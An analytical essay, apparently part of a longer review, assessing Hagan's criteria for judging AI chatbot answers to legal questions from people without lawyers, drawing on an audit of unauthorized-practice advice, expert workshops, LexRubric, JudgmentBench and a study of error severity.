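Hagan claims that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps is worth more than an accurate one that does not tell the person what to do. Her example only partly supports this. In the vague answer, the AI just tells a tenant that her landlord is violating state law. In the useful one, it gives a hedged time limit, "often 7 days", and links to county forms and a local legal aid service. The second answer is better, but if 7 days is a common limit, it is also accurate. The example shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that some accuracy is worth giving up for clear steps.

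Deadlines and filing steps make an answer actionable, but Hagan finds that errors in them are the most harmful. She adds that partly true answers are more dangerous than completely wrong ones because people tend to believe them. For example, an answer that gives a deadline as "often 7 days" could mislead a tenant in Alder County, where the limit is five.

An example with invented numbers shows how both of her findings can be true. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tenants who get the vague answer find out about the deadline anyway and meet it. Of 100 who get the "7 days" answer, 20 check their own deadline and file on time, and the other 80 file on the seventh day. If half of those 80 live in places that allow at least seven days, 60 tenants in total file on time, twice as many as with the vague answer. But if all 100 live in Alder County, where the deadline is shorter, only the 20 who checked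 file on time, fewer than the 30 with the vague answer.

Hagan's claim can therefore be true for tenants nationally but false for those in a particular county. A benchmark that reports only a national average would not show this. The direction of the error matters too. A tenant who is told she has three days when she has five may have to rush, but she will probably keep her right to be heard.

Hagan would hedge the number and refer the tenant to someone who can help. The hedge keeps the answer honest, but it protects only people who act on it. The students' interviews give some reason to doubt that people will, since even participants who said they distrusted the tool seemed to accept its figures. Stronger warnings could discourage people from acting at all.

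The referral is more promising, since calling or writing to someone was the most popular next step in the students' interviews. But legal aid offices are overstretched, and a tenant with five days may not get an appointment in time. Court staff can often help sooner with this question, because telling her the deadline counts as legal information, not advice.

Hagan's approach works best when the hedge comes with a quick way to check. For example, a chatbot could tell a tenant, "Some courts allow only five days, so call the clerk today to confirm your date." This is no more precise than "often 7 days", but a tenant who doesn't call will still know to hurry. That wording is safe only if no court where she might live has a shorter limit. To be sure of that, the chatbot needs to know her county, and then it should be able to look up the actual deadline.

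## Reception, later evidence and limits

Hagan wrote her criteria for other people to build on, but so far her own Lab has done most of that work. The best-documented use elsewhere is modest. New York Courts reprinted the paper in a packet for a lawyers' training session on AI and access to justice, held on April 11, 2024. The packet also listed Beiser's article, an opinion piece urging law schools to embrace AI, and an online article from a Harvard law and technology journal. Lawyers who attended may have learned from the paper, but including it did not commit the courts to using its criteria.

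Citations of Hagan's 2023 paper are easy to overcount, because she is also one of the many co-authors of LegalBench. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* and Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) both cite LegalBench, and Lou and Shin also cite an article on eviction data that Hagan co-wrote. Both papers study AI help for people without lawyers, but neither cites the 2023 paper.

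Her criteria are also missing from the reference list of *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review of 234 documents from eight jurisdictions. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned the review. The omission is weak evidence about what the reviewers read, because the list has fewer than half as many entries as the number of documents reviewed. They also searched mainly through organizations' own publications and catalogues of formal standards, which are unlikely to include a workshop paper.

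The review suggests a use for Hagan's work, because most existing standards assume that a lawyer stands between the AI and the client, while Hagan starts from a person who has only the chatbot. The reviewers found little guidance on referring people to human help, which her criterion on service handoffs addresses. They found even less on recognizing vulnerable users. Some of Hagan's experts wanted chatbots to ask about threats to a person's physical safety, but the Lab's list has no separate criterion for vulnerability.

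### Recommending steps or refining questions

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked a different group of experts how chatbots should answer legal questions and got more cautious advice. In August 2023, three months before Hagan began her interviews, they held seven workshops with 12 attorneys, four law professors, three law students and a researcher. They drew 33 cases from Reddit's r/legaladvice and from legal practice, covering family, criminal, housing and employment law. Each expert picked a few cases and chose among seven kinds of reply, from a content warning to a recommended action, or wrote their own.

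Most of the experts' choices fell in the middle of that range, where the AI gives relevant information or helps the user work through the question. Few wanted the AI to recommend actions, and none chose a content warning. They talked most about having the AI ask follow-up questions, much as a lawyer does at a first meeting, until the user knows what to ask and what kind of expert to look for.

The experts had several reasons for limiting the legal advice a chatbot gives. Users leave out facts that could change the answer, and they can often act on legal advice at once, for example by firing an employee, whereas a patient usually needs a professional to carry out treatment. A chatbot also lacks a lawyer's professional liability for bad advice and duty of confidentiality. Some experts would let it state that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not tell a man who fell asleep in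 his parked car after drinking whether he had broken that law.

Hagan answers such caution by arguing that most people who ask AI for legal help have no lawyer. A refined question is valuable to someone who can take it to an attorney next week, but a tenant who can't get an appointment still has to act before her deadline.

The two positions overlap. Hagan wants a chatbot to give people specific steps, such as how and when to respond to an eviction case. Many of these steps count as legal information, which most of the experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops would let a chatbot provide. Both groups of experts also wanted the AI to ask for missing facts. They differed more on warnings. The workshop experts wanted a chatbot to state its limits, such as having incomplete information, whereas several of Hagan's experts thought disclaimers would frighten people or go unread.

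The remaining disagreement probably depends a lot on whom the researchers asked. Hagan recruited heavily from legal aid and access to justice organizations, whose staff see what happens to people who get no help. Cheong and colleagues recruited practicing attorneys and academics, and those who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers. OpenAI gave their project a grant, though the experts they recruited favored limits on what chatbots should say.

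### Unauthorized practice as a measure of quality

Hagan doubts that the rules on unauthorized practice of law are a good measure of an answer's quality. *Auditing Chatbots* is useful here because it includes both a large test based on those rules and a smaller review of the answers' quality.

For the large test, the researchers collected 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each into a first-person account followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled on. They sent these prompts to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's location and three times without, and collected 26,910 replies. By their count, 58.4% of the replies contained advice that courts reserve for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and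 newer models tended to have higher rates.

These figures do not measure how often chatbots give such advice in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to elicit it. They also do not measure how often the advice was bad. In one Ohio foreclosure case, the audit counted a reply as advice if it named the documents the homeowners should file, supplied a template or cited specific legal authorities. Hagan's criteria treat clear steps, directions to paperwork and citations as strengths. The audit could therefore give an excellent answer the same label as a harmful one.

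The audit defends the rules on the grounds that they protect people from more than wrong answers. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets, act loyally and answer to a disciplinary body, and a client can sue for malpractice. Someone who relies on a chatbot has none of these protections. But the audit also cites research showing that lawyers file more complaints about unauthorized practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

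The rules also depend on where a person lives. In England and Wales, according to the Legal Services Board, anyone may give legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorization. In the United States, the law on chatbots giving legal advice is unsettled. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. A ruling could decide whether a chatbot may help someone like that claimant, but not whether a particular answer is right.

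### What the attorneys found in the answers

For the smaller review, four attorneys each read ten conversations, each with three replies. One attorney specialized in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury. The panel was small, and the attorneys saw the researchers' labels beside the conversations, which may have influenced them. But their comments are specific enough to test individual criteria.

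Elicitation, or asking users for relevant facts they haven't mentioned, has the strongest support. A personal injury attorney noted that chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although laypeople tend to "just focus on broken bones". Attorneys in all three fields reported this failure to elicit facts, and a grader using the original 22 criteria could have missed it, so the 2023 experts were right to propose adding elicitation.

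The attorneys also criticized chatbots for accepting the user's view of the problem, which supports the criterion on understanding. A legal aid technologist had suggested to Hagan that an answer should offer alternatives in case it had misread the question. Whether an answer offers alternatives would be easier to check than whether a chatbot "fully understands" someone, but the Lab has not added the suggestion to the list.

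Other comments fit Hagan's expert ratings less well. Her experts rated robustness near the bottom in importance because too much detail can overwhelm people. But the immigration attorney warned that chatbots' lists of forms and evidence were incomplete, and that the government might reject or deny an application as a result. A tenant can often protect her position by filing one form on time, while an immigration applicant may need every form and piece of evidence. Ratings of what matters in one field of law may therefore be wrong for another.

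The audit also complicates the criterion on actionable steps. An attorney found one set of very specific instructions "[w]orrying in its certainty" because people who followed them alone would rarely succeed. A grader using the Lab's list would credit the clear steps without asking whether the person could carry them out. The attorneys liked it when chatbots encouraged people to seek help and listed resources, which supports the criteria on empowerment and service handoffs.

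The list omits confidentiality, and this gap is more serious because chatbots are also judged on how well they elicit facts. The immigration attorney objected when a chatbot asked about visa overstays, arrests and past removals without protecting the answers, yet a grader could easily count those questions as good elicitation. Cheong and colleagues explain that conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent or prosecutor may be able to obtain them. A better criterion would credit only questions the chatbot needs to ask and require a warning before sensitive ones. For example, a chatbot needs a tenant's county and the date the papers arrived to work out an eviction deadline, but not her immigration status.

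The list also covers only the first answer. In the audit, 81.0% of replies suggested consulting a lawyer or another outside source of legal help, but the rate fell between the first and second replies for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A grader who read only first replies would overestimate how often chatbots refer people to human help. Hagan's focus on the first answer is reasonable because participants in the Lab's interviews sent few messages, but a person with a real eviction case may ask follow-up questions.

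### Tidy questions and messy ones

Hagan's criteria apply to answers, but a benchmark's results also depend on its questions. Lou and Shin apply the criticism of bar exams to legal benchmarks in general. Lawyers have already removed irrelevant details from the questions, supplied the important facts and made the stage of the case clear, so the scores may overstate how well AI will serve self-represented litigants.

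Lou and Shin tested this with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it, which is sensible because the models are well behind the current best and few people misspell every second word. The experiment also did not test what happens when people leave facts out, which is the most important problem for elicitation.

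Their argument is stronger than their experiment. They cite a study in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the laypeople reported the legally relevant details less effectively. Even a benchmark based on real requests can leave out this difficulty. *LexRubric* started with more than 50,000 real queries to Chinese legal services, but screened them for completeness, among other things, and rewrote some of the unclear ones. That makes grading fairer but also removes messages like "renters rights", which one of the Lab's interview participants typed. Hagan was right to start from people's own accounts, and anyone who builds a benchmark on her criteria would need to keep those accounts as written.

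*LexRubric* also suggests how much work would remain. Its legal experts first agreed on general standards, similar to Hagan's, for matters such as seeking information and adapting to jurisdiction. They then wrote separate criteria for each of the benchmark's 649 questions, 12,337 in total. Annotation cost about $154,000. A US version would need correct answers for many states and counties, and someone would have to update them whenever a deadline changed.

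### Checklists against choices

*JudgmentBench* offers some support for the Lab's move from rating criteria to choosing between whole answers. Its researchers prompted an AI model to write excellent, good and intermediate responses to 30 commercial law tasks, so they knew the intended order. They then had 51 lawyers either score the responses with detailed rubrics or choose the better of two.

When the lawyers chose between two responses, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored responses with a rubric, that response came out ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The difference was larger once the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments into a ranking for each task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relationship, rankings based on choices averaged 0.908 and those based on rubric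 scores averaged 0.150. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Part of the trouble was that responses of different quality earned the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Hagan's list could have the same weakness, since two answers may both contain "clear steps" even though one set of steps is much better.

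Length explains some of the advantage of choices. The better responses were usually longer. When the researchers reversed this pattern in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better responses was associated with length. Greater length may reflect useful analysis in a commercial memo, but a frightened tenant may stop reading a long answer. If the Lab's experts share this preference for longer responses, their choices could push chatbots toward the long answers that Hagan's reviewers warned against.

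Unlike choices, rubrics also record which criterion an answer failed, and a developer needs that information to fix a wrong deadline.

### Errors, harms and outcomes

All these methods judge the content of an answer. Hagan separates errors, which the provider of an answer makes, from harm, which happens to the user. In her example, a tenant sends her landlord an incorrect AI answer, which gains her time. A grader should still mark the error, and the same answer may fail another tenant whose landlord has a lawyer. But an error count would record a failure even though the first tenant benefited, and it would miss the harm to a tenant who loses her home after following accurate advice to withhold rent.

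Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, divides the risk of failure into three parts that a measure of harm would need to include: how often an error occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools make errors, but not how severe the errors are or how easily people detect them. Hagan's criteria on misrepresentation also cover only whether an error is present.

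The difference can reverse a ranking of chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gives the wrong deadline to 10 of every 100 tenants, but the dates are so odd that eight of those tenants call the court and learn the right one. Another gives the wrong deadline to only four of every 100, but the dates are plausible and nobody checks. The second chatbot makes fewer than half as many errors, but it leaves four tenants with the wrong date, while the first leaves two.

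Some errors are almost impossible for a user to catch. Williams points out that a reader can look up an invented case but can't tell from the answer alone that a relevant rule is missing. A model rule that New York judges may adopt would require people without lawyers to review their AI-assisted filings just as attorneys must, though they have no training in how to do it.

Hagan's studies do not connect her criteria to what later happened to anyone. Her experts' ratings are forecasts of benefit and harm. Court results would be a crude way to check those forecasts. *JudgmentBench* notes that a strong legal brief can lose on bad facts, and a tenant who owes six months' rent may likewise lose after excellent help. Whether she filed on time, attended the hearing or reached a legal aid office would be a better measure of the answer she got.

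The forecasts are also imprecise. If the 21 experts' scores for a criterion had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points even if the experts had been chosen at random, and Hagan relied on volunteers. The order of criteria with similar averages therefore means little, though the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring criteria is probably real.

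The 2023 paper contains no graded answers, so it is unknown how consistently graders would apply the criteria. Conditions were favorable in the audit, where two of the researchers labeled 102 replies for legal advice using detailed rubrics they had written themselves. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Graders who had only the Lab's short definition of empathy would probably agree less. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time.

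The evidence also covers a narrow range of legal problems and places. Hagan meant her criteria for civil problems in general, but the Lab has tested them mainly on US landlord and tenant questions. The audit's attorneys reviewed US immigration, foreclosure and injury cases, but no evictions. Their disagreement with Hagan's experts about detail could come from differences in the field of law, the people or the method. Having the same experts judge answers in several fields would help to separate these explanations.
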